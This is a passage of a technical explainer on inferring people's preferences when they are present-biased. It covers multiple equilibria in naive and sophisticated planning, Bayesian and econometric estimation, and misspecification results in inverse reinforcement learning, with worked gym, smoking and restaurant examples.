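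The steps persist because the selves disagree. If today's self saves slightly more than the step requires, her next self will spend all of the extra, and today's self doesn't value that enough to save it. If she saves slightly less, her next self will drop back a full step. The next self is indifferent between the two steps, but today's self prefers the higher one because she gives relatively more weight to the periods after next. She therefore saves exactly enough to reach the step. Many different staircases can persist in this way. Krusell and Smith concluded that they could not rule out two identical people in the same situation making different decisions, whereas a finite horizon gives a definite answer.

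Having several solutions also makes the model hard to solve on a computer. In one special case, the saving problem has a known smooth solution, so researchers can check whether an algorithm finds it. Maliar and Maliar (2006) quote Krusell and Smith, who reported "fundamental problems in finding algorithms that succeed in producing accurate solutions", at least when people face little individual uncertainty.

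Harris and Laibson addressed the problem by adding uncertainty. In *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers* (2001), they studied people with random income who cannot borrow freely. When present bias is strong, consumption can jump, or even fall as wealth rises, but neither happens when β is close enough to 1. In *Instantaneous Gratification* (2013), they used continuous time and let the length of the present shrink towards zero. The solution is then unique, and the person's value function matches that of a time-consistent person with a different utility function. This makes the model much easier to solve, but it requires assuming that the extra weight on "now" covers only an instant.

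Some results hold in all the solutions. Cao and Werning (2018), in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, give conditions under which, in every Markov equilibrium, a person either saves at every wealth level or runs down her wealth at every level. Which she does depends only on whether the interest rate is above or below a threshold set by her impatience. They also prove that equilibria always exist and that in some cases there are several. Their result is about rules for every wealth level, while Krusell and Smith's staircases cover a range of wealth near the resting point. Whether a person's wealth is growing or shrinking can therefore tell a learner something about her impatience even if the learner doesn't know which equilibrium she follows, though how fast it grows is less reliable evidence.

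Cao and Werning (2016), in *Dynamic Savings Choices with Disagreements*, analysed a broader game in which decision makers take turns in power and value spending more while they hold it. Hyperbolic discounting is the special case in which the strength of their disagreement is constant.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2015) proved in *Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* that the standard model has no continuous saving rule if wealth has a strictly positive lower bound. Such rules do exist if the person can choose lotteries over her wealth next period. Similarly, the daily task has a solution that is the same every day only if she can randomise. *On uniqueness of time-consistent Markov policies for quasi-hyperbolic consumers under uncertainty* gives conditions under which uncertainty about next period's circumstances leaves only one stationary rule.

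### Ways to get one answer

The simplest remedy is to impose a deadline for the daily task. Let V be the person's long-run cost when she wakes up with the task undone. On the last day V is 2.5. The day before, waiting feels like ½ × (1 + 2.5) = 1.75, which is less than the 2.5 cost of doing the task, so she waits and V is 3.5. One day earlier she waits again, and V is 4.5. The day before that, waiting would feel like 2.75, so she does the task and V is back at 2.5. V keeps cycling through these three numbers however far back the modeller goes. For a time-consistent person, V stays at 2.5.

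If the deadline is day 30, the sophisticated person does the task on day 3. If it is day 31, she does it on day 1, and if it is day 32, on day 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same point with horizons of about a thousand periods. A modeller who adds a last date for convenience is therefore choosing one of the three solutions arbitrarily.

Another remedy is to add random shocks to utility, so that the task is a little more or less unpleasant on some days. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, uses such shocks to prove that its model with no last date always has a stationary solution, meaning one with the same rule in every period. If shocks vary continuously, a person is almost never exactly indifferent, so any forecast of her later choice probabilities implies one set of choice probabilities for today. These change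 smoothly as the forecast changes, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some forecast must match the probabilities it implies. Abbring and colleagues point out that Peeters (2004), who studied such problems with a finite number of states, needed random choice to guarantee a solution. The proof by Abbring and colleagues doesn't show that the solution is unique.

Noise has a similar effect in the daily task. Suppose each self chooses by softmax and earlier selves know it. Waiting feels like ½ × (2.5 + 1/p), so a constant daily probability p must satisfy

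p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(1/(2p) − 1.25))).

The right-hand side falls as p rises, because a person who is more likely to do the task later has less reason to do it now. The equation therefore has exactly one solution for any α. The solution is 0.46 when α is 1 and 0.42 when α is 5, and it approaches 0.4 as noise disappears.

A modeller who works backwards from a distant deadline may not find the constant solution. With α at 5, the predicted probability settles at 42 percent if the deadline is far enough away. With α at 10, it swings from below 1 percent to about 85 percent as the deadline moves, although a constant solution of 41 percent still exists. Shocks therefore help most when choices are fairly noisy. The modeller also has to assume how the shocks are distributed.

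The modeller could instead adopt a selection rule, such as always choosing the solution that is best under the person's long-run preferences. For the daily task, this rule selects doing it on day 1, while a rule that favours the first self selects day 2. Either rule gives a definite prediction, but it requires an assumption about how the person's selves coordinate that does not follow from her utilities, β and δ.

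Finally, the modeller can treat the equilibrium as an unknown and infer it along with the other unknowns. This option best reflects the modeller's uncertainty, but it requires finding all the solutions for every set of parameters the learner considers, and their number changes with the parameters. When β is ½, the number of deterministic solutions to the daily task is its cost rounded up to a whole number, so a cost of 10.5 would give eleven. The saving problem can have infinitely many solutions.

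### What several solutions do to a likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that the observation model assigns to the observed choices, given some utilities and parameters. If several solutions exist, the utilities and parameters alone don't determine it. For example, the probability that a sophisticated person does the daily task on day 3 is 1 in one deterministic solution, 0 in the other two, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 in the random one.

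A learner that always selects the solution with the lowest long-run cost would predict that every sophisticated person acts on day 1, whatever her β and cost. If someone acted on day 3, the learner could explain the delay only as noise or as a sign that she wasn't sophisticated.

Suppose the learner knows that the cost is 2.5 and wants to compare a β of ½ with a β of 0.6. At 0.6 the person accepts only one day's delay, so she acts on day 1 or day 2 in the deterministic solutions and with probability 0.6 each day in the random one. If she is seen to act on day 3, how strong that evidence is depends on what the learner assumes about the equilibrium.

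| Assumption about the equilibrium | Probability of day 3 if β = ½ | Probability of day 3 if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the random solution | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Every solution equally likely | 0.286 | 0.032 |
| Each deterministic solution equally likely | 0.333 | 0 |

Depending only on how we assume a solution is selected, the same observation favours the stronger bias by a factor of 1.5, by a factor of about 9, or with certainty. We cannot test that assumption from the choice itself.

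More data will not necessarily help if people follow different solutions. Suppose a third of a population follows each of the three deterministic solutions. Then a third of people do the task on day 1, half of the rest do it on day 2, and everyone left does it on day 3. A learner that assumes everyone follows the same solution might infer that delay becomes more costly each day, though every day is the same. Abbring and colleagues warn that when people follow different equilibria, a person's history can predict her choices even when her current state is known. They suggest first recovering each person's choice probabilities, using standard methods for unobserved differences between people.

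Once a learner has these probabilities, it may not need to solve the game. A sophisticated person correctly predicts her own behaviour, so her observed choice frequencies are also her forecast. If she does tasks like this one with probability 0.4 a day, she expects waiting to delay the task by an average of 2.5 days, and the learner can calculate what waiting is worth to her for any β. This requires enough observations in every state that matters, all from the same solution. It does not work for naive and partially naive people, because their forecasts differ from what they go on to do.

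## Estimating utilities and naivety together

A modeller who can predict a person's choices, and has a rule for cases with several solutions, can work backwards from observed choices to estimate the person's utilities and β̂ together.

### From a plan to a posterior

Let θ stand for all the unknowns together: the utilities, β, δ, β̂ and the softmax parameter α. The learner starts with a prior P(θ), which expresses how plausible each combination is before it sees any choices. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, its revised view after seeing actions a_1, a_2 and so on in states s_1, s_2 and so on:

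P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(a_1 | s_1, θ) × P(a_2 | s_2, θ) × …

The learner computes each factor by working backwards and applying softmax to the values of the current actions. If the person knows that her later selves will choose noisily, her forecast V̂ averages over the actions they might take.

Doubling every utility and halving α leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the learner has to fix the unit, for example by setting a known cost to 1. Independent priors on β and β̂ give weight to pairs in which β̂ is below β. To exclude these overly pessimistic people, the learner can put its prior on (β̂ − β)/(1 − β) instead, which is 0 for a sophisticated person and 1 for a naive one. When all the consequences arrive within a few days, the learner can usually fix δ at 1.

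With few unknowns, the learner can calculate the posterior on a grid. Twenty values for each of five unknowns make 3.2 million combinations, and each needs its own backward calculation. With more unknowns, the usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The learner starts from one θ and proposes a nearby one. It moves there if the posterior is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the new posterior divided by the current one. Over time it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It spends little computation on implausible combinations, but it still has to solve the person's planning problem at every step. Methods that follow the slope of the likelihood are less suitable when choices are nearly noiseless, because the predictions jump as β̂ changes.

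### The unused gym membership

In the gym example, joining costs 1 and exercising costs 16. A person with a β of ½ joins if the benefit e exceeds both 18 and 16/β̂, and then exercises only if e exceeds 32.

Suppose she joins and never goes. The learner knows β and the costs, assumes no noise, and starts with uniform priors on e, from 0 to 50, and on β̂, from 0.5 to 1. Each combination of e and β̂ either predicts what she did or rules it out, so the posterior is uniform over the combinations in which e is below 32 and above both 18 and 16/β̂. These make up 19 percent of the prior. The mean of e rises from 25 to about 26.3, and the mean of β̂ rises from 0.75 to about 0.81.

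The means have hardly changed, but the learner has ruled out every e below 18 or above 32 and has learned how the two unknowns are related.

| If β̂ is | e lies between | Mean of e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 29.1 and 32 | 30.5 |
| 0.6 | 26.7 and 32 | 29.3 |
| 0.7 | 22.9 and 32 | 27.4 |
| 0.8 | 20 and 32 | 26 |
| 0.9 or more | 18 and 32 | 25 |

A nearly sophisticated person joins only if she values exercise almost enough to go, while a naive person joins even if she values it much less, so e and β̂ are negatively correlated in the posterior, at about −0.39. Learning that her β̂ was 0.6 would raise the estimate of e to 29.3, and learning that e was 20 would raise the estimate of β̂ to 0.9.

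In all the remaining combinations, e is more than 17, so exercise is worth the effort to her in the long run. A learner that assumed β was 1 could not explain her behaviour without noise, since anyone without present bias who joined would also go.

If the learner doesn't know β, there is a further trade-off, because the stronger her present bias, the more she might value exercise and still stay at home. Even if she is completely naive, only values of e between 17.25 and 20 fit her behaviour when β is 0.8, and none fit when β is above 15/16.

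If her choices are noisy, she may instead have joined by mistake. Suppose α is 1 and she expects her later self to be equally noisy. Someone with an e of 10 has no reason to join but does so 27 percent of the time. The learner then gives just over a quarter of the posterior probability to values of e below 16, at which exercise is not worth the effort, and the mean of e falls to about 21. With α at 5, someone with an e of 10 joins less than 1 percent of the time, and values below 16 get about 1 percent of the posterior. The prior on α therefore largely determines whether the learner attributes an unused membership to naivety or to a mistake.

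### A label or a number

The learner can treat the person's type as a label, such as "naive" or "sophisticated", or as a continuous β̂. In the gym example without noise, a learner that allowed only those two labels would be certain that the woman was naive, because a sophisticated person never joins without going. It would then put e between 18 and 32, with a mean of 25. The learner would be certain only because its model leaves out partially naive people. For example, a woman with an e of 31 and a β̂ of 0.55 is close to sophisticated, but she would also join and stay at home.

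The report-writing example shows the same problem. If someone's β is known to be ½ and she writes the report on the first Saturday, neither the naive nor the sophisticated label can explain her choice, but a β̂ between 8/13 and 5/8 can. A learner that allows only those two labels would have to treat her choice as a slip. If β were unknown, it could also conclude that she had no present bias. A learner with a continuous β̂ could then conclude the same, because a uniform prior on β̂ gives the range from 8/13 to 5/8 a probability of less than 2 percent.

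Labels have practical advantages, though. The learner needs to solve only two planning problems for each set of utilities. Labels also suit hyperbolic discounting, where partial naivety has no standard definition, and they make mathematical results easier to obtain. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) studies what can be inferred about β from when people act, and its central proof covers only sophisticated and fully naive people. A sophisticated person makes no forecasting errors, so the proof can replace her recursive planning problem with a system of linear equations. This doesn't work for a partially naive person.

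Treating β̂ as continuous can also make an estimate look more informative than it is. In the report-writing example, everyone with a β̂ of 5/8 or more waits until the last Saturday. If the learner observes only this choice, its posterior within that range has the same shape as its prior. A continuous prior also gives zero probability to a person being exactly sophisticated or exactly naive. To allow for these cases, the learner can give each of them some probability of its own and spread the rest over the values in between.

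### Restaurants on a grid

Evans and colleagues appear to have been the first in machine learning to infer a person's utilities together with whether she is naive or sophisticated. They used labels and the hyperbolic curve. Let d be the delay from which she evaluates an outcome, C the probabilities with which she chooses, and EU the expected utility of an action. Their planner is

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU_{s,d}[a])

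EU_{s,d}[a] = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{s′,d+1}[a′]]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. To forecast a′, the naive planner uses C(s′, d + 1) and the sophisticated planner uses C(s′, 0). Both still discount what follows from a delay of d + 1, since today's self is doing the evaluating. To find out what either actually does, the modeller sets d to 0.

In the main example, people walk around a small grid of streets to choose where to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Each restaurant gives an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later, so doughnuts can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards.

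Suppose, for example, that k is 1, that doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, and that the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later. The nearer doughnut branch is four steps from the start, the branch on the way to the café is five, and the café is eight. From the start, the café is worth 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82 and the nearer branch is worth 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67, so Alice sets off for the café. One step from the second branch, doughnuts are worth 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 and the café is worth 1.4, so she goes into the branch.

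Beth has the same utilities but foresees this. The short route would lead her to the second branch, which is worth 0.52 to her at the start. If the longer route takes ten steps, the café is worth 0.68 by that route, slightly more than the nearer branch. If it took eleven steps, she would go straight to the nearer branch for doughnuts.

Suppose the learner knows everything except the café's delayed utility. Alice's walk implies that it is between about 4.4 and 11.6. Below that range she wouldn't have set out for the café, and above it she would have walked past the doughnuts. Beth's detour implies a value between about 5.8 and 11.6, because above 11.6 she could trust herself on the short route. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their posteriors, where Beth's route was most likely when the café's utility was in balance with the strength of her discounting.

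Their learner also allowed for people being wrong about the world. Someone who takes Beth's route may be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she strongly believes the shop is open, but it is no evidence either way if she knows the shop is closed. The learner put uniform priors on the utilities, the person's beliefs, k and α, and compared naive, sophisticated and non-discounting planners. Evans and colleagues wrote the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models, and calculated the posterior by enumerating a grid.

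In one example, the learner observed a person eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by the route that avoids temptation. It inferred with probability 0.59 ± 0.05 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. The 0.59 is only modest support for the café, and it depends on the prior for α. It rose when Evans and colleagues used a prior that made high noise less likely.

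### Comparing the learner with human judges

Evans and colleagues invented Alice and Beth, so they had no record of what the two really wanted. Instead, they ran three experiments comparing the learner's inferences with people's intuitions.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier episodes that suggested she preferred the café. They then rated, from 1 to 3, four explanations that the researchers had chosen from the most common answers in a pilot study. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above alternatives such as wanting variety or a long walk.

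In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the walker was well informed. Thirty-one explained a version of Alice's route and 40 explained a version of Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. The learner and the human judges agreed on the three best explanations in each case. Both ranked mistaken beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. The learner did so because naive or sophisticated planning produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities, so the routes are fairly unlikely overall under either kind of planning. Naivety is usually hard to infer from a single walk, even one that looks like a textbook case.

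In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three choices, and 54 percent inferred that the person preferred the café. This is close to the learner's 0.59, but an even split is within the reported margin of 7 points. The result shows that many people don't simply count choices, but it doesn't establish that most people would infer this preference.

Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because the judges may share the learner's assumptions and be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues named a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities for further work. Researchers could test the method more directly by inferring people's preferences from some of their choices and comparing the results with evidence gathered in another way.

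### The same problem in econometrics

Economists had been solving a similar problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. They observe a series of choices, such as a bus company's decisions about when to replace engines, and estimate the utilities that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the economists' standard model and a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning have nearly the same mathematics.

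In the economists' version, the person always chooses what is best for her, but each option's utility includes a random shock that she can see and the analyst can't. If the shocks follow the bell-like type 1 extreme value distribution, her choices look like softmax to the analyst. The more the shocks vary, the smaller α is. Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2010. In this method, the learner chooses the most random behaviour that matches the observed averages, which gives the same formula.

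A future choice has a different value under the two accounts of noise. If the shocks are real reasons, a person benefits from choosing after she has seen them, but she gets no such benefit if noise is error, as in the planner of Evans and colleagues. Consider a naive person with an e of 16, who expects exercising and staying at home each to be worth 0 on average, and set α to 1. If noise is error, she values having the choice at 0 and joins with a probability of 27 percent. If it comes from shocks, she values the choice at 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and joins with a probability of 34 percent. Two analysts who both used softmax but treated noise differently would therefore infer different utilities from the same memberships.

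Economists have two main ways to fit the model. The nested fixed-point method tries a set of utilities, solves the person's planning problem, calculates the likelihood, and repeats this until it finds the best fit. The other method, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, uses how often people choose each option to calculate what the future is worth to them, which avoids solving the problem repeatedly.

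Present bias complicates both. Without it, the expected value of a choice before the shocks arrive is the logarithm of the sum of exp(value) over the options, often called the log-sum. With it, the log-sum gives only the value to the self who will choose, and today's self weighs that self's future differently. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, derives the correction for sophisticated people. With shocks of scale 1,

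V(s) = log Σ_a exp(W(s, a)) + (1 − β)δ Σ_a P(a | s) E[V(s′) | s, a]

where W is the value of each action to the self who chooses and P is the probability that she takes it.

The correction can be large. For a sophisticated gym member with an e of 32 and a β of ½, exercising and staying at home are both worth 0 when she chooses, so she exercises half the time and the log-sum is 0.69. The correction adds ½ × ½ × 32 = 8. An analyst who left it out would put the value of the choice to her earlier self at 0.69 instead of 8.69.

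For a partially naive person, β̂ replaces β in this formula, and P becomes her forecast of her own choice probabilities, which the analyst can't observe. Hotz and Miller's shortcut therefore works for sophisticated people, because they forecast correctly and the analyst can use their observed choice frequencies, but not for anyone with a β̂ above β. Tsubota accordingly sets β̂ equal to β. The nested method can still handle partial naivety in principle, since the analyst can solve for the forecast at any β̂, but the analyst then has another unknown to estimate and a second planning problem to solve for each set of parameters.

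A refinement of Hotz and Miller's method also loses its main advantage when people are present-biased. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed in 2002 that small errors in the estimated choice frequencies barely affect the calculated values, because a person who already chooses optimally gains almost nothing from a slight change in her behaviour. A present-biased person does gain from such a change, so errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the estimated values. For example, if the gym member in the last example went 51 percent of the time instead of 50, her long-run value would rise by about 0.16.

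Tsubota tested his maximum-likelihood estimator on simulated sophisticated people who each made 16 choices between two options. In one test with 10,000 people, a β of 0.85 and a δ of 0.9, he recovered a utility of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.012, but the standard errors were 0.197 for β and 0.152 for δ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains that β and δ are hard to separate because they mostly affect choices through their product, which analysts can estimate much more precisely. Tsubota began each search with utilities at 95 percent of their true values, so the test doesn't show whether the estimator would find them from a poor starting point.

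Fang and Wang estimated β̂ in their mammogram study, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that Fang and Wang's proof that β̂ can be identified from the data was incorrect.

### Larger problems

Gyms and street grids have few states, but a person's real circumstances can vary in far more ways than a computer can list. Researchers have recently made much progress on problems this large for time-consistent people. Rawat and Rust describe a route-choice model with 360 million parameters that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted to 110 million trips from Google Maps. GLADIUS, an estimator by Kang and colleagues (2025), uses neural networks to approximate values and doesn't require a model of how states change. Oğuz and Bray (2026) report that avoiding the repeated planning problem makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

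These methods all rely on a single value function to describe both what a person chooses and how much she values the future. Under present bias, one function can't describe both. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models people as a pair of systems with different discount rates and faces a version of this problem, because its sophisticated planner does not have one value function of the standard recursive form. Rawat and Rust do not discuss present bias, and they say there is "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people.

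How hard it would be to adapt the large-scale methods depends on the type. Sophisticated people look easiest. Their V is the long-run value of what they actually do, so for any candidate utilities, a learner could estimate it from recorded behaviour with temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each state using the states that follow it. For naive people, the learner could use standard methods, since they expect to follow the best possible plan. But this plan includes actions they rarely take, and a record of people who never go to the gym contains little information about what would happen if they did. For partially naive people, the learner would have to solve the game between imagined selves with bias β̂. The data don't show this game, and it may have several solutions.

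Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, present a method whose structure others might borrow. They assume that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead and that this number varies with the situation. Their method trains several planners with different horizons on one shared reward function, then estimates how much weight to give each planner in each state. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard method, and 71.8 percent of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9 percent.

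A learner could replace the horizons with different values of β̂ and estimate a weight for each. But better predictions wouldn't necessarily mean better estimates of what people want. Kim and colleagues found that their shared reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement in prediction came mostly from modelling how people plan.

Limited foresight can also be mistaken for naivety. Suppose a person without present bias looks far enough ahead when she joins the gym, but considers only the effort, and not what follows it, when the time comes to exercise. She joins if e is more than 17 and then stays at home, however large e is. She does what the naive member did, but her behaviour doesn't imply that e is below 32.

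Approximation helps little when a problem is small enough to solve exactly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) found in simulations that exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat methods that learn from samples. A researcher with a small problem can therefore calculate the posterior on a grid, as Evans and colleagues did, and add β̂ as another dimension.

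## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong type

A learner with little data often has to fix a person's type in advance. The published estimators in Tsubota and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* do the same, assuming that everyone is sophisticated. If the assumption is wrong, the learner may still find utilities that fit a person's choices well, but they won't be her actual utilities. The errors are easy to calculate in the gym example, where joining costs 1, exercising a period later costs 16, the benefit e comes a period after that, and the person's β is ½.

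### Someone who never joins

Suppose a sophisticated person has an e of 30. Joining and exercising would be worth 30 − 17 = 13 to her in the long run, but she knows that she would stay at home when the time came, so she doesn't join. The learner observes only this choice, and is given the costs and a uniform prior on e from 0 to 50. If it allows for present bias, it is also given β.

| Type the learner assumes | What it infers | Mean of e | Chance that exercise is worth the effort in the long run |
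|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | e is below 17 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Naive | e is below 18 | 9 | 6% |
| Sophisticated | e is below 32 | 16 | 47% |

Only the learner that assumes sophistication still gives 30 a nonzero probability. Its mean of 16 is a poor estimate, but it remains uncertain. The other two are confident in wrong estimates, and watching her for longer won't correct them, because she turns the gym down every time and each refusal fits their models perfectly.

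### Someone who joins and never goes

A naive person with an e of 24 joins because she expects to exercise, but then stays at home. A learner that assumes she is sophisticated or has no present bias can't explain this without adding something to its model.

Modelers usually add softmax noise. Suppose α is 1 and the noise represents errors, which the person also expects to make in her later choices. Each learner can then look for the e that makes her two choices most probable.

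| Type the learner assumes | Best-fitting e | Probability of joining and staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 0 | 0.27 |
| Sophisticated | about 31 | 0.54 |
| Naive | 25 | 0.94 |

The learner that assumes no present bias infers that she gets nothing from exercise and joined by mistake, because anyone who valued exercise would probably have gone. Its estimate of e is far too low. From the same two choices, the learner that assumes sophistication infers that she joined for a 35 percent chance of going. That chance is worth the fee only if the benefit is large, so this learner's estimate of e is too high.

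The learner could instead add a utility m for membership itself. If choices are noiseless, a person without present bias who joins and stays at home must have m above 1 and e below 16. The same holds for a sophisticated person, except that e must be below 32.

With records from many people, an invented liking for membership can hide the error completely. Suppose that everyone in a population has an e of 24 and an α of 1. Naive and sophisticated members both exercise 2 percent of the time, so a learner that knows β and α can recover e from their visits whichever type it assumes. But 95 percent of naive people would join, compared with 28 percent of sophisticated people. If the population is naive and the learner assumes sophistication, it can match the 95 percent by giving membership a utility m of 3.9, almost four times the fee. If the population is sophisticated and the learner assumes naivety,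 it can match the 28 percent with an m of −3.9. In both cases, the learner reproduces the frequencies of joining and exercising exactly.

### Which way the error runs

A learner that wrongly assumes sophistication concludes that the person foresaw and accepted the outcome. If it sees a naive person join a gym, it will overstate the later benefit. When the reward is immediate and the harm comes later, it will understate the harm.

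Suppose a former smoker can spend the evening at a bar, which is worth 1 to her. Once she is there, a cigarette would be worth 10 immediately and cause harm h one period later. Her β is ½, so at the bar she smokes if h is below 20, whatever her type. A naive person always goes, because she expects to smoke only if smoking is worth it in the long run. If h is below 20, a sophisticated person knows she will smoke, so going is worth 1 + ½(10 − h) to her, and she stays away if h is between 12 and 20.

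If h is 16, the naive person goes to the bar and smokes. A learner that assumes sophistication infers that h is below 12, and a learner that assumes no present bias infers that it is below 10, which would make smoking good for her on balance. The sophisticated person with the same h stays at home. A learner that assumes naivety cannot recognise this as self-protection, so if it also assumes that choices contain no noise, it must conclude that she dislikes the bar.

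When the learner knows the utilities and wants to estimate β, assuming the wrong type distorts the estimate of β instead. O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema examples, with costs or rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a β of ½, again illustrate this.

| Task | Her type | Saturday she acts | β inferred with the right type | β inferred with the opposite type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Naive | 4 | below 0.6 | below 0.23 |
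| Report | Sophisticated | 2 | 0.38 up to 0.6 | no value fits |
| Film | Naive | 3 | 0.38 to 0.62 | no value fits |
| Film | Sophisticated | 1 | 0.6 or less | 0.23 or less |

When the opposite type can explain a person's choices at all, it makes her look much more present-biased than she is. A sophisticated person would put the report off until the last Saturday only if the cost of 13 felt like less than 3. A naive person would use the coupon on the first Saturday only if she preferred 3 now to 13 later.

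A small error about β̂ usually does less damage than getting the type completely wrong. If someone with a β̂ of 0.5 refuses to join the gym and the learner assumes 0.51, it infers that e is below 31.4 instead of 32. Sarver's task with growing costs is an exception. If the learner takes the person with a β̂ of 0.51 for a fully sophisticated one and sees her do the task at a cost of about 468, when it cost 1 on the first day, it must infer that her β is below 1/468, or about 0.002, instead of 0.5.

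### When the type makes no difference

A learner can use a person's choice without knowing her type if she has no later choice of her own to predict, as when a gym member decides whether to exercise or a smoker at a bar decides whether to light up. The learner still needs the right value of β, the present-bias parameter.

The type also doesn't matter when the later choice is clear to everyone. If the person joins the gym and goes, as anyone with an e above 32 would, the learner infers the same range for e whichever β̂ between ½ and 1 it assumes. But the assumed type can matter even when all types behave alike. Someone with an e of 10 declines to join whatever her type, but the learner infers an upper limit on e of 18 or 32, depending on the type it assumes.

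In some saving problems, the learner infers the same β whether it assumes the person is naive or sophisticated. Suppose that her utility is the logarithm of what she spends, that she earns a constant return on her wealth and has no other income, and that she expects each later self to spend some fixed share of what is left. Leaving wealth W to those selves is then worth ln(W)/(1 − δ) plus a constant. The share she expects them to spend affects only the constant, which doesn't depend on what she spends today. She therefore spends the same fraction of her wealth whether she is naive or sophisticated.

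### What theorists have proved about wrong models

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in an observation model are harmless. In their framework, the person turns utilities into choice probabilities by one rule, but the learner assumes a different one. With unlimited data, the learner infers utilities that would produce the observed probabilities under the rule it assumes. The error is harmless if those utilities always rank every possible plan in the same order as the person's true utilities. A weaker standard requires only that the same plans are best.

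A learner that assumes perfect choice fails both standards if its model of the person is wrong in any way. A softmax learner meets the strict standard only if its sole mistake is about α, which merely rescales the utilities. It meets the weaker standard if and only if, in every situation, the person might take any action but takes the best one most often. The theorem therefore shows that a softmax learner that ignores present bias can fail even the weaker standard, because the gym member with an e of 24 most often stays at home, although going is better for her in the long run.

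They also proved that almost no learner is robust to a wrong discount factor, because some changes to utilities leave choices unaffected at only one discount factor. Suppose someone without present bias joins a gym with an e of 30, and the learner assumes her discount factor is 0.9. It could add 900 to the utility of joining and subtract 1,000 from whatever she does next as a member. At a factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, so the learner has no reason to prefer the original utilities to the altered ones. If her real factor is 0.91, they no longer cancel, and joining and exercising is worth 9.3 under the original utilities but −0.7 under the altered ones. A system using the altered utilities would therefore advise her not to join.

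A learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a badly wrong utility function. Skalse and Abate presumed otherwise in 2023, then tested the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between two utility functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all plans alike. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the inferred and true utility functions are nearly unrelated. In any model where choice probabilities vary continuously with utilities, small changes in the observed probabilities can also lead to a large error.

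These are worst-case results, and they depend on letting the learner consider odd utilities like the 900 and the 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the utilities might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true ones satisfy the restriction. In the gym example with only e unknown, mistaking a factor of 0.91 for 0.9 moves the limit on e by just 0.2. But under the same restriction, assuming the wrong type still moved the limit from 32 to 18.

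Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred utilities, but their proof uses a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also proved that, under an extra condition, the expected squared error in the utility parameters is at most a constant times the average difference between the assumed and actual choice probabilities, so a more accurate model of people reduces the maximum expected error.

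The condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action starts to become less likely as a utility parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. Sophisticated people can violate this condition. As the harm h of smoking rises, a sophisticated person goes to the bar until h passes 12, stays away until it passes 20, and then goes again because she can trust herself not to smoke. A naive person goes at every value of h. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a learner that infers h from a sophisticated person's evenings out.

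Hong and colleagues also derived a bound for myopia, which they model as a lower exponential discount factor. The bound grows in proportion to the gap between the real factor and the assumed one, but it is loose for patient people. With two actions, utilities between −1 and 1, and factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choice probabilities is 200. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 99 percent of the time is only 1.6.

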